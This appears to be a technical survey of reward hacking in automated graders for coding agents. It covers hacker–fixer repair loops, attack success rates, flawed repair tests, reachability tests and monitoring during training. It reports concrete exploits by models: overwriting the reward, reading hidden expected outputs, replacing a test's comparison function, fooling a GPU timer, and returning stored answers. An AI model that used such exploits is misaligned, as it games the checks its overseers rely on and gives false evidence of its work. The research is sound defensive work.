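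Isolation is harder when the grader has to run the agent's code. In early versions of the *Multi-step SWE* graders, a submission could start a background process that overwrote the reward. One submission read the expected outputs from the disk and passed 62 of 133 test cases. The graders now run submitted code under a user account that cannot write the reward or read the expected outputs.

### The hacker–fixer loop

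The remaining weaknesses are in the checks themselves, and the hacker–fixer loop searches for them one at a time. Each round of the version by Zeng and colleagues has five steps:

1. **Attack.** A model reads the task, the grader's source code and the list of files. It gets up to three attempts to earn the reward without doing the task, and learns from its failed attempts. A judging model separates exploits from honest solutions.
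2. **Repair.** A second model, the fixer, sees the exploit and several correct solutions. It can edit the grader, the agent's environment or the list of files, but not the task description.
3. **Review.** A third model rejects the repair if it weakens a check without replacing it, hides the tests or changes what the task requires.
4. **Replay.** The repaired grader has to accept every solution in a stored collection of correct ones.
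5. **Fresh attempt.** A model that has seen neither the reference solution nor the grader tries to do the task honestly, and has to pass. Its solution then joins the collection.

If a repair fails a check, the fixer gets the reasons and can try again. If the repair passes, the repaired grader is attacked in the next round. The loop runs for at most 15 rounds. It cost an average of $1.45 in model fees per Terminal Bench task.

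The fresh attempt can catch errors that the replay misses. On a task to build an image classifier, one repair shortened the list of files, and all 11 stored solutions still passed. But the fresh solver had put part of its program in a separate file that the repair had removed from the list, so its correct solution failed. The fixer added the file back and kept the new checks against cheating.

### What a low attack rate can hide

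On Terminal Bench, GPT-5.6 Luna attacked and repaired the graders. Zeng and colleagues then tested them with Opus 5, a stronger model. The table gives success rates per attempt.

| Stage | Honest attempts | Blind attacks | Hinted attacks | White-box attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original grader | 93.1% | 69.9% | 95.4% | 99.3% |
| Separate sandbox | 94.4% | 30.1% | 18.3% | 96.1% |
| After 2 rounds | 92.8% | 18.3% | 10.5% | 76.8% |
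| After 5 rounds | 91.8% | 13.1% | 7.2% | 72.9% |
| After 10 rounds | 91.5% | 12.7% | 7.2% | 67.0% |
| After 15 rounds | 91.2% | 12.1% | 5.2% | 63.1% |

The honest success rate fell by only about two points, so the graders did not become safer by rejecting everything. The success rate of blind attacks fell from 69.9% to 12.1%, which suggests that the loop fixed most of the problem, but white-box attacks still succeeded 63.1% of the time, down from 99.3%.

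With three attempts per task, Opus 5 hacked 18 of the 102 tasks blind and 73 with the source code. So at least 55 tasks still had an exploit that three blind attempts missed. The low blind rate shows that the remaining exploits are hard to find, but it is a poor measure of how many there are.

The blind rate is closer to what a policy in training would face, but such a policy gets far more than three attempts and may already know the source code if the grader was public before its training. Neither the blind rate nor the 63.1% predicts what training would find, so an evaluator should report both rates.

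The gap was even larger on KernelBench. In the earlier hacker-fixer paper, Gemini 3.1 Pro turned 15 publicly reported exploit strategies that the loop had not seen into 133 attacks on one task. Hardening the grader cut their success rate from 62% to 0%. This was a fair test of whether the repairs covered known exploits, but the attacks were fixed in advance, so the attacker could not adapt to the repaired grader.

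Zeng and colleagues later hardened 53 KernelBench tasks with their own version of the loop. Opus 5's blind and hinted attacks then failed every time, but its white-box attacks succeeded in 81.1% of attempts and on 88.7% of the tasks. The graders differed from those in the earlier paper, but the results show that a grader can block every known exploit and still have many unknown ones.

### One large repair or many small ones

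A developer could also collect many exploits first and repair the grader once. Zeng and colleagues tested this by collecting up to 15 successful attacks per task in at most 45 attempts, then giving them to the fixer all at once. With the same checks on repairs as in the loop, Opus 5's white-box attacks still succeeded 83.3% of the time, compared with 63.1% after the full loop. Without the checks, the attacks succeeded 72.5% of the time, but the honest success rate fell to 83.0%.

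On the Astropy task, a single repair missed an exploit that the loop fixed. Both methods added tests that the agent could not edit, but after the single repair the grader still relied on a comparison function from the NumPy library. The submission could replace that function with one that never reports an error. In the loop, the attacker used this exploit, and the fixer removed the grader's dependence on the function. In later rounds, the attacker found ways to invent answers for the tested cases, skip tests and exit early. Opus 5's white-box attacks succeeded in all three attempts after the single repair and in none after the loop.

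The full loop cost about six times as much as the single repair ($1.45 per task compared with $0.24), so part of its advantage could come from the extra computation. But two rounds of the loop, with at most six attack attempts per task, had already reduced the white-box rate to 76.8%, lower than the single repair with checks achieved after up to 45 attempts. This suggests that attacking the repaired grader is useful in itself.

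Wang and colleagues also alternated attacks and repairs, using BenchJack on four benchmarks that had no fatal design flaws. The share of hackable tasks fell from nearly 100% to below 10%, and on WebArena and OSWorld it reached zero within three rounds. That zero covers only BenchJack's attacks, just as the 0% on KernelBench covers only the 133 known attacks.

### Repair tests that do not work

Many repairs consist of new tests, and a new test can be wrong in two ways. Suppose a model proposes three tests to block the two-year list on the leap-year task:

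| Proposed test | Correct program | Two-year list | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 should give True | Passes | Fails | Blocks the exploit |
| 2100 should give True | Fails | Fails | Rejects correct work |
| 2022 should give False | Passes | Passes | Blocks nothing |

Running each test on both programs exposes the two bad tests. Rajan ran this check on tests that Claude Sonnet 4 wrote to repair tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result on the reference solution, 65 (61.9%) rejected it. The bugs Rajan examined included a wrong import path and a check for the opposite of the documented behaviour.

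Asking a model whether a test works was unreliable too. A judging model classified the test as blocking its exploit in 92 cases. Rajan could check 61 of these by running the code, and the verdict was correct in 31 of the 61. In another 14, the test rejected the reference solution, and in the remaining 16 it accepted both the reference and the exploit. After Rajan filtered out tests that rejected the reference, the verdict was still correct in only 26 of 42 cases.

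Because of these errors, the judge marked 7 of the 8 hackable tasks as repaired in the run without the filter, but running the tests confirmed only one. A developer who relied on the judge would have put six defective graders back into use. The sample is small, and models newer than Sonnet 4 may do better.

The checking software can also fail. One of Rajan's scripts applied only the parts of an exploit patch that fitted the code, then ran the tests. A test could then appear to block an exploit when the script had applied only part of it. Rajan recommends that the software stop with an error unless the whole patch applies.

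With these checks in place, models can write useful tests. Rajan later found a working test for 290 of 324 wrong fixes in the SWE-smith training data, and for all 23 tasks that Claude Sonnet 5.5 had hacked in SWE-bench Pro V2. Each test accepts the reference and rejects the wrong patch. A different wrong patch might still pass, so the repaired tasks need to be attacked again.

Sonnet 5.5 hacked those 23 tasks even though SWE-bench Pro V2's maintainers had already spent 404 hours repairing or removing 480 of the original 731 tasks.

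### The cost of a strict grader

A grader can have an attack success rate of zero and still be useless, like the jsonschema checker that rejected every probe. The loop's final grader for KernelBench in the earlier paper came close to this extreme. It blocked all 133 known attacks but also rejected every honest solution by Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7.

To save time, the researchers tested each repair only with the reference solution. That solution never used `load_inline`, a standard function for adding custom graphics code, although the task instructions showed it. When a repair blocked the function, nothing in the loop detected the problem until a fixer noticed and corrected it in round 11. Later rounds then copied the faulty check back from the shared store. After the loop, an extra repair relaxed two checks, which brought the honest success rates back to 98% and 92% while the attack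 rates stayed at zero.

The same relaxation did more harm at an earlier stage. After five rounds, it raised the honest rate for Gemini from 0% to 98%, but it also raised the success rate of the known attacks from 5% to 41%. Before the relaxation, the grader had seemed secure partly because it was rejecting correct work.

On Terminal Bench, the earlier loop did have a model attempt each task after every repair, but the honest success rate still fell from 76.1% to 65.2%. In one task, the agent had to fix a program for logistic regression, a statistical method. The fixer added tests that compared the program's calculations with a reference. These tests stopped agents from faking a successful result, but they also rejected valid solutions that used a slightly different formula.

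When Zeng and colleagues removed all three checks on repairs (the review, replay and fresh attempt), the honest success rate ended at 71.2% instead of 91.2%. White-box attacks also succeeded less often, in 57.5% of attempts instead of 63.1%, so someone comparing only attack rates would have chosen the worse grader. The replay alone accounted for 3.6 points of honest success. Removing only the fresh attempt did not lower the honest rate, so its average benefit is less clear than the image-classifier example suggests.

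In training, rejecting correct work can cancel out the benefit of blocking exploits. With a weak KL penalty and independent outputs, the share of exploits approaches $p_E/(p_E + p_C)$, where $p_E$ and $p_C$ are the starting policy's rates of rewarded exploits and of correct work that the grader accepts. If these rates are 1% and 10%, the limit is 1/11, or about 9%. If a repair blocks half of the exploits but rejects half of the correct work, the limit is 0.5/5.5, still about 9%. A repair lowers this share only if it removes a larger fraction of the exploits than of the correct work.

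### When the search stops

The loop usually stops when the attacker fails. Zeng and colleagues label a grader "robust" when all three attempts in a round fail, provided the loop has accepted at least one repair and no earlier attack on the current version earned the reward. They say this label describes what happened in the search and does not guarantee that the grader is secure.

Three failures are weak evidence, so the loop will stop too early on some tasks. If the attacker can hack each of 100 tasks in half of its independent attempts, the loop would wrongly stop on about 12 of them in a single round.

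A stronger attacker may also find exploits that the first one misses. On the KernelBench averaging task, the loop labelled the grader robust after the five repairs in the table. Opus 5 then found a sixth exploit, which was to move the calculation to the computer's main processor. The timer measured only the graphics processor, which now did almost nothing, so the program looked extremely fast.

*MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on Xiaomi's language models, describes a stricter stopping rule used before an actual training run. An attacking agent searched the coding environments for exploits and developers fixed what it found, repeating this until the agent could not exploit any environment. Audits during training still confirmed exploits, though in fewer than 2% of rollouts. With about 25,000 rollouts in each training batch, 2% would be about 500. A grading agent set the reward for confirmed exploits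 to zero, which should have kept training from reinforcing them, but exploits it missed could still be rewarded.

*Avalon-M1* (2026) reports a similar experience. Its developers audited their environments before training but still merged 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories during the run. Some of these only repaired broken tasks, but audits during training also found real leaks, such as an environment whose feedback included the names of hidden tests.

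Some graders cannot be repaired by adding checks. One Terminal Bench task requires the agent to overwrite a file several times before deleting it. From inside the container, the result looks the same as an ordinary deletion, so no test run there can verify that the agent overwrote the file. The developer has to redesign the task or remove it.

### Preparing for a stronger policy

Developers often have to prepare a grader for a policy that will become stronger than any model they have now. The Terminal Bench results are evidence that a weaker attacker can help. Luna's repairs reduced the white-box success rate of all three stronger models, including GPT-5.6 Sol (from 82.4% to 49.3%) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (from 83.3% to 40.2%). In the earlier paper, repairs by Gemini 3 Flash lowered the blind success rate of Opus 4.7 on KernelBench from 61% to zero.

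Much of this benefit came from letting the weaker model read the grader. When Luna attacked blind, without reading the grader, Opus 5's final white-box success rate was 91.2%, only slightly lower than with the sandbox alone. In the earlier KernelBench experiment, a blind attacker without the shared store gave up after two rounds, and the loop labelled the grader robust. Opus 4.7 could still hack that grader in 61% of blind attempts, the same rate as before.

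Repairing a grader against a blind attacker can make it easier to exploit. On Terminal Bench, the earlier paper found that a loop of blind attacks and repairs raised the success rate of hinted attacks from 42.9% to 50.7%. The attacker had never tried the exploits in the hints, so the fixer did not block them. The repairs also added scripts to the grader that those exploits could interfere with.

Both papers excluded tasks that the weaker model could not solve, because the loop needs honest solutions to check its repairs. This is an important gap in the evidence, since training reinforces exploits most strongly on hard tasks. To use the loop on those tasks, a developer would need correct solutions from people or a stronger model.

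More rounds with the same attacker may not be enough either. Opus 5's white-box success rate fell by 19.3 points in the first two rounds but by only 3.9 points in the last five. The earlier paper suggests replacing the attacker as models improve, on the grounds that models of the same generation tend to find the same exploits. During training, a developer could do this by using recent checkpoints of the policy as attackers. Zeng and colleagues also propose running the loop alongside training, but they have not yet tested whether it reduces reward hacking in the trained policy.

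## Putting the two measurements together and stating what has been shown

Once the repairs are done, the evaluator should repeat both measurements on the final grader, first with ordinary rollouts by the policy that will enter training and then with a search by attackers told to cheat. Each measurement may or may not turn up exploits, so there are four possible cases.

| Ordinary runs | Deliberate search | What this supports | What to do next |
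|---|---|---|---|
| None seen | None found | The policy's exploit rate is probably below the bound, and these attackers failed within their budget | Test the detector and the attackers on planted exploits, then train with checks running |
| None seen | Some found | The grader is hackable, but this policy seldom or never exploits it yet | Repair the grader, and test whether training could reach whatever is too costly to repair |
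| Some seen | None found | The search missed at least one exploit | Show the exploit to the attackers and search again |
| Some seen | Some found | Training could reinforce an exploit from the first step | Repair or remove the affected tasks before training |

When neither measurement finds an exploit, the evaluator still has to know that the tools work. One way to check is to plant a known loophole in a few tasks and see whether the detector flags it and the attackers find it. The search should also include fuzz probes, since they exposed loose graders on Terminal-Bench-Science that no attack had broken.

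MiMo-V2.6 is an example of the third case. Its developers' attacking agent could no longer exploit any environment, but audits during training still confirmed exploits. In the fourth case, the evaluator should compare the exploits themselves, because the search may have missed the one the policy uses.

### None seen, some found

In *RewardHackingAgents*, Atinafu and Cohen (2026) measured natural and scripted cheating on the same tasks. An agent had to improve a machine-learning model on one of three tasks, such as classifying images, by editing files in its workspace. The workspace also contained the scoring script and the test data, so the agent could cheat by changing the script or training the model on the test data.

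Scripted attacks succeeded by both routes in all 240 episodes with an unprotected workspace. Ordinary agents, asked only to improve the score, tried to change the scoring in half of their episodes, but the logs never showed them using test data in training.

Atinafu and Cohen then computed the score with a clean copy of the script that the agent could not edit. Ordinary agents no longer cheated in any of 480 episodes, but the scripted attacks still succeeded every time by training on the test data. An evaluator who watched only the ordinary runs would have missed that one of the two ways to cheat still worked.

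These numbers are weak evidence about current models, because the agents ran on TinyLlama, with 1.1 billion parameters, and Qwen1.5-7B, which are both small and old. Each of two agent designs supplied half of the ordinary episodes, so the 50% could mean that one design always changed the scoring and the other never did. The logging could also miss files read by a separate process. The 100% shows only that the loopholes could be used, because a script written to use a loophole doesn't have to discover it.

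In this case, the next step is usually to repair the grader without first checking whether training would reach the exploit. The hacker–fixer loop cost $1.45 per task, probably less than a training experiment would. Whether training would reach the exploit matters more when a repair would reject honest work, or when the developer would have to drop the task.

A developer with hundreds of hackable tasks can start by fixing the exploits that work on many of them. The developer can then fix exploits on tasks the policy rarely solves legitimately, because training reinforces a rewarded exploit most strongly there. Fixing an exploit that depends on a secret in the grader is usually less urgent.

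### Benchmarks with both kinds of evidence

On DeepSWE 1.1, the two measurements give almost the same result when both are counted by task. Rajan's one-shot attacks hacked 9 of 112 tasks (8.0%). The model reviews confirmed 12 passing leaderboard patches as wrong, and these came from 8 of the 103 tasks on which Rajan had checked patches (7.8%). The 12 wrong patches were only 0.9% of the 1,344 reviewed, but that is a share of patches and can't be compared directly with the share of tasks hacked.

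The two sets of tasks also seem not to overlap. Rajan left out tasks that already had a repair, and 103 is 112 minus the nine hacked tasks. If those nine were the ones left out, all eight tasks with wrong passes had resisted the attacks, and the two methods together found at least 17 tasks with weak tests. One blind and one white-box attempt per task would then have missed about half of them.

The wrong passes were not necessarily cheating, because Rajan did not judge intent. They were concentrated in a few tasks. When Rajan ran the new tests on every model's passing patches for the eight tasks, 31 of 437 (7.1%) failed, including 19 that nobody had reviewed.

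The looser rule of Yao and colleagues rejects 43.5% of passing DeepSWE runs, almost 50 times the estimate under the other rule. Under either rule, DeepSWE belongs in the fourth case, because false accepts were both seen in ordinary runs and found by deliberate search.

Cole, Dimakis and colleagues (2026), in *OWE-Bench*, looked for exploits in ordinary runs on tasks they had already attacked. They built 26 long engineering tasks, such as speeding up a database or designing an aircraft. Before accepting a task, they told agents to maximise its score without doing the engineering, and also gave agents the grader's source code. The later exploit audit excluded these trials, so it has no attack success rate to compare with the natural exploit rate.

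Cole and colleagues then ran 14 models eight times on each task without asking them to cheat. Language models read all 2,912 logs, and the researchers checked by hand each finding they counted. They found exploit attempts in 38 trials (1.3%). Eight of these attempts (0.3% of all trials) earned some reward.

Attempts to interfere with the grading never raised a score, because a separate machine graded the work with its own clean files. GPT-6.1 Sol tried and failed to recreate hidden answers by guessing the random seeds used to generate them. Gemini 4 Argon hard-coded fast results for publicly known functions in seven trials, but failed the hidden checks each time.

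Most of the attempts that earned reward exploited one task, in which models had to write a program that turned technical drawings into editable three-dimensional parts. In ten trials, the program returned stored copies of the public examples, and six of those trials earned some reward. Cole and colleagues had set the task's baseline at 0.098, the score of such a copy, so on the leaderboard's scale three of the six scored zero and the other three scored 3 to 21 points out of 100.

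A small reward of this kind could matter more in training than on a leaderboard. If one rollout in a GRPO group of eight earns 0.098 and the other seven earn nothing, its advantage is

$$\frac{0.098 - 0.098/8}{0.098 \times \sqrt{7}/8} = \sqrt{7} \approx 2.65$$

which is the same as for a full reward of 1. The 0.098 cancels because the algorithm divides by the standard deviation. A developer can avoid this by subtracting the value of the known shortcut and setting negative results to zero before training.

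DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had no recorded attempts in its 208 trials, which covered only 26 tasks. Cole and colleagues warn that this does not establish that the model never makes such attempts.

### Why models pass hackable tasks more often

If an audit flags the right tasks, we might expect models to score higher on them, because a weak grader accepts more solutions. Rajan tested this with 134 public submissions to SWE-bench Verified. The submissions' pass rate was 28.6 percentage points higher on the 28 tasks that Claude Sonnet 5.5 had hacked than on other tasks of the same human-rated difficulty. The gap was positive for 130 of the 134 submissions.

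But most of it has a simpler explanation. An attacker can hack a task only if it can write a patch that passes the tests, and when such a patch is easy to write, the task is often easy to solve honestly too.

Suppose 20 tasks have equally weak tests. Ten need a change to one line, and ten need coordinated changes across many files. An attacker may hack only the first ten because its patches for the others don't run. Honest models will also do better on the first ten, so the flagged tasks will have a higher pass rate even if no model cheats.

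Rajan's data fit this explanation. All 28 hacked tasks were among the 32 where Sonnet 5.5 had passed the tests with any patch, right or wrong. Flagging all 32 gave a gap of 27.1 points, close to the 28.6 points for the hacked tasks alone. When Rajan compared the hacked tasks with random sets of tasks that the attacker could pass equally often, a gap as large as theirs was not clearly unusual (p = 0.09). Combining three attack runs gave clearer evidence that hackability itself contributes to the gap (p = 0.014), but Rajan calls the effect modest.

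Nor do the 134 submissions count as 134 independent confirmations, because they all attempted the same 49 tasks.

The strongest reason not to validate an audit this way is a mistake Rajan made. The first audit, with Claude Sonnet 4, flagged 14 tasks, three of them wrongly, because they had passed only with the correct fix. The gap for the 14 tasks was 14.1 points and appeared in 123 of 134 submissions. Removing the three errors cut it to 7.6 points. Because the errors had made the audit look better, the evaluator has to validate an audit by checking the exploits directly.

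### Would training reach what a search finds?

Evaluators can reasonably discount some attack results. On Terminal-Bench 4.1, Rajan found hacks only with an attacker that had read the grader. In one of these hacks, a formal proof passed because a custom command switched off part of the proof checker. On SWE-bench Verified, Sonnet 5.5 hacked far fewer tasks when it could not see an excerpt from the correct fix. A policy in training normally sees neither the grader nor an excerpt from the correct fix, and no prompt tells it to cheat.

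Some evidence also suggests that training does not always exploit available errors. Zhang found that false accepts during training closely matched those the policy produced before training, with no sign of growth. In OWE-Bench, few ordinary runs included an attempted exploit.

But a cheating prompt gives the attacker no new information about the grader. It mainly makes the attacker more likely to try an exploit, and training on the reward can do that too. In the LeetCode experiment, no prompt told the model to cheat, and it almost never tried the loophole before training. By the end of training, it usually passed by using the loophole.

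Models also use shortcuts without being asked to cheat. In *BAITBENCH*, seven agents worked on three machine-learning tasks with planted shortcuts they did not need. On average, judges classified 57.1% of the runs as reward hacking. A prompt with a validation rule lowered the average only from 60.2% to 54.0%, although GPT-5.4's rate fell from 62.2% to 37.8%. Because the researchers planted these shortcuts, the rates do not measure how often agents find accidental ones.

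A reward that gives partial credit can reveal a secret, such as the 20-letter code that a policy could almost never guess. If each correct letter earns one twentieth of the reward, a systematic search can find the letters one at a time in at most 20 × 26 = 520 attempts. An exploit that a search would almost never find with a pass/fail reward could therefore be easy to find with partial credit.

Whether a rare exploit is likely to appear in a large training run depends on how many tasks it works on. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a run with over 100 million rollouts and nearly one million tasks, or about 100 rollouts per task. An exploit that works on only one task and occurs once in 10,000 attempts has about a 1% chance of appearing in that run. If it worked on every task at the same rate, it would appear about 10,000 times.

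This makes exploits of shared grading code much more worrying than exploits of a weak check in a single task, even when a search needs the source code to find either. The evidence for discounting attacks is strongest for exploits that need a secret or work on only one task, and weakest for those that any agent could guess and reuse.

Reflection used a compromise when checking its software tasks. A judging agent first wrote down the requirements without seeing the hidden tests, then looked for gaps in those tests and tried to pass them with incorrect programs. The judge could use the source to search efficiently, but a bypass counted only if the policy could have discovered it from the information available to it. The rule's weakness is that someone must decide what a policy could discover, and a stronger policy may discover more.

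### Testing reachability before the main run

A short training run gives more direct evidence. The evaluator makes two copies of the policy and trains both on the hackable tasks, with the same settings and random seeds. One copy gets its reward from the original grader, and the other from the repaired one. The evaluator also grades the first copy's work with the repaired grader, but does not use those grades for training. If the exploit rate rises only in the first copy, training can reach and reinforce the exploit.

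The pair needs to be repeated several times because finding a rare exploit is partly luck. If one run has a one-in-three chance of finding it, three runs will all miss it about 30% of the time. The runs also need to be long enough. In the LeetCode experiment, exploits outnumbered correct solutions only after 80 to 100 steps, so a much shorter test might have missed this. If the exploit rate doesn't rise during a run, that supports a claim only about the number of steps tested.

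Prefilling takes less compute. The evaluator writes the first few words of an exploit as if the policy had produced them, then samples continuations to estimate how often the policy completes the exploit. The evaluator then uses the policy's probabilities to calculate how likely it was to write the opening itself. EleutherAI's estimates also used openings that the policy had not written.

Suppose the policy completes the exploit in 60% of attempts after a certain opening. A million rollouts would probably contain no exploit by this route if the policy writes that opening once in a billion rollouts, but about six if it writes it once in 100,000. The 60% shows that the policy can and will carry out the exploit once it has started, but doesn't measure how often it starts. Other openings may lead to the same exploit, so this calculation gives a lower limit on the starting rate. Training can also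 raise the rate of an opening that appears in honest solutions.

The evaluator can also combine the two methods by fine-tuning a copy of the policy on a few examples of the exploit before the short run. If the exploit then becomes more common, the original policy may be safe only because it has not found the exploit. If the exploit dies out, discovering it by chance is less likely to matter. Khalifa and colleagues saw both outcomes after fine-tuning different models on data with about 1.2% cheating.

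None of these copies should go into use afterwards, since training on exploitable tasks can teach a model to cheat elsewhere.

### Checks to keep running during training

Even a careful test covers only policies close to the starting policy. The developer therefore needs a second measurement during training, one that does not affect the reward. *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) describes a suitable design. Each task has a scorer that the agent can read and sometimes edit. A separate evaluator recomputes the result in an isolated container, using data the agent cannot reach.

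If the held-out grader takes too many resources to run on every rewarded rollout, the developer can run it on a random sample. If 3% of rewarded rollouts are exploits, a sample of 100 has a 95% chance of including at least one. Repeating the check every few training steps would also show whether the share of exploits is rising.

A gap between the two graders is a reason to read the rollouts, but it doesn't prove cheating. In OWE-Bench, work scored an average of 18 points higher on the cases the agents could test than on hidden ones, and 134 of 896 attempts at software tasks passed every visible check but scored zero on the hidden workloads. Some hidden cases differed from the visible ones by design, and honest work can also fail to generalise. Whether the gap widens during training is more informative than its size at any one moment.

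The held-out grader has to stay out of the reward to remain an independent check. Once the developer uses its output to decide which rollouts to reinforce, training will favour exploits that pass both graders, and the developer will need another independent check.

Reflection's training of Beam, an open-weight model, shows how reviews can work alongside this. The system graded software patches in a separate environment, and developers removed later project history that could reveal the solution. In software and terminal tasks, a judging model then examined the final patch of each rollout that had passed. If it found reward hacking, the system set the correctness score to zero, so the rollout received the same reward as a failed attempt of equal length.

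Beam discovered new exploits during the run, even though an adversarial agent with a catalogue of known exploits had already helped to filter the terminal tasks. Reflection updated the judge's instructions as the new exploits were found, and removed tasks where they appeared.

The judge saw only the final patch, so it could easily miss that the policy had copied a correct answer. Reflection also monitored the model's reasoning for signs that it intended to cheat, but did not use the monitor to set the reward. Penalising suspicious reasoning could teach a model to hide its plans and cheat anyway.

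Other reviews looked at groups of rollouts for the same software task. Judges searched for suspicious passes and for nearly identical patches with different grades. When every rollout in a group failed, they checked whether the task was hard or the environment was broken.

New tests from such reviews can be useful on old rollouts. The reduced version of Yao and colleagues' audit reuses tests in this way, and on three benchmarks it recovered 72.4% of the full audit's rejections at 15.4% of the cost. But the reduced audit does not review each new failure, so someone should confirm a failure before treating it as an exploit.

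Beam's later behaviour shows that such checks do not remove every tendency to cheat. Cole and colleagues found exploit attempts in 9 of Beam's 208 trials in OWE-Bench, though none earned a reward. Nobody can tell how much the checks helped, because there is no version of Beam trained without them for comparison.

### A model verdict

A final verdict should state what the evaluator tested and what remains untested, including anything untested outside the grading program. *BenchShield* (2026) argues that the evaluation's boundary includes every component on the path from what an agent can see or change to its final reward. In the July 2026 Hugging Face incident, agents in an OpenAI evaluation went outside the grader's own code and attacked another company's systems. Protecting the boundary is not enough, however, because an agent can exploit a weak test without violating that boundary.

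The table gives an invented example for a set of 1,000 programming tasks, of which 991 remained after repairs.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Policy | Checkpoint 12, with the training prompt, tools and sampling settings |
| Ordinary rollouts | One on each of 300 random tasks from the final set; no confirmed exploits |
| Bound | At most 1.1% of rollouts at 95% confidence, if the detector catches 90% of exploits, as it did in a test |
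| Attackers | Two named models, one stronger than the policy |
| Access | Blind, hinted and white-box |
| Budget | Three attempts per attacker at each level of access, or 18 per task, each up to 30 minutes |
| Probes | 20 wrong and 5 correct outputs per task; the final grader accepted none of the wrong ones and rejected 0.6% of the correct ones |
| Confirmed exploits | 84 tasks before repair, 21 of them hacked blind; a new attack on the repaired tasks hacked nine, which the developers removed |
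| Reachability | Three 100-step runs with the original graders; an exploit that overwrites the tests spread in two |
| Untested surface | Network access, the software that starts the sandboxes, stronger attackers, and the policy after training |

In words, the verdict could read:

Before training, Checkpoint 12 exploited the reward in at most 1.1% of ordinary rollouts on these 991 tasks (95% confidence, assuming the detector catches 90% of exploits). After repairs and removals, no known exploit remained open following 18 attempts per task by two named attackers. One of the repaired exploits had spread in short training runs, so the developers will check 100 rewarded rollouts with a held-out grader every ten steps. They have not tested the network or the sandbox software. A change to the policy's starting point, prompt, tools or grader requires a new test.
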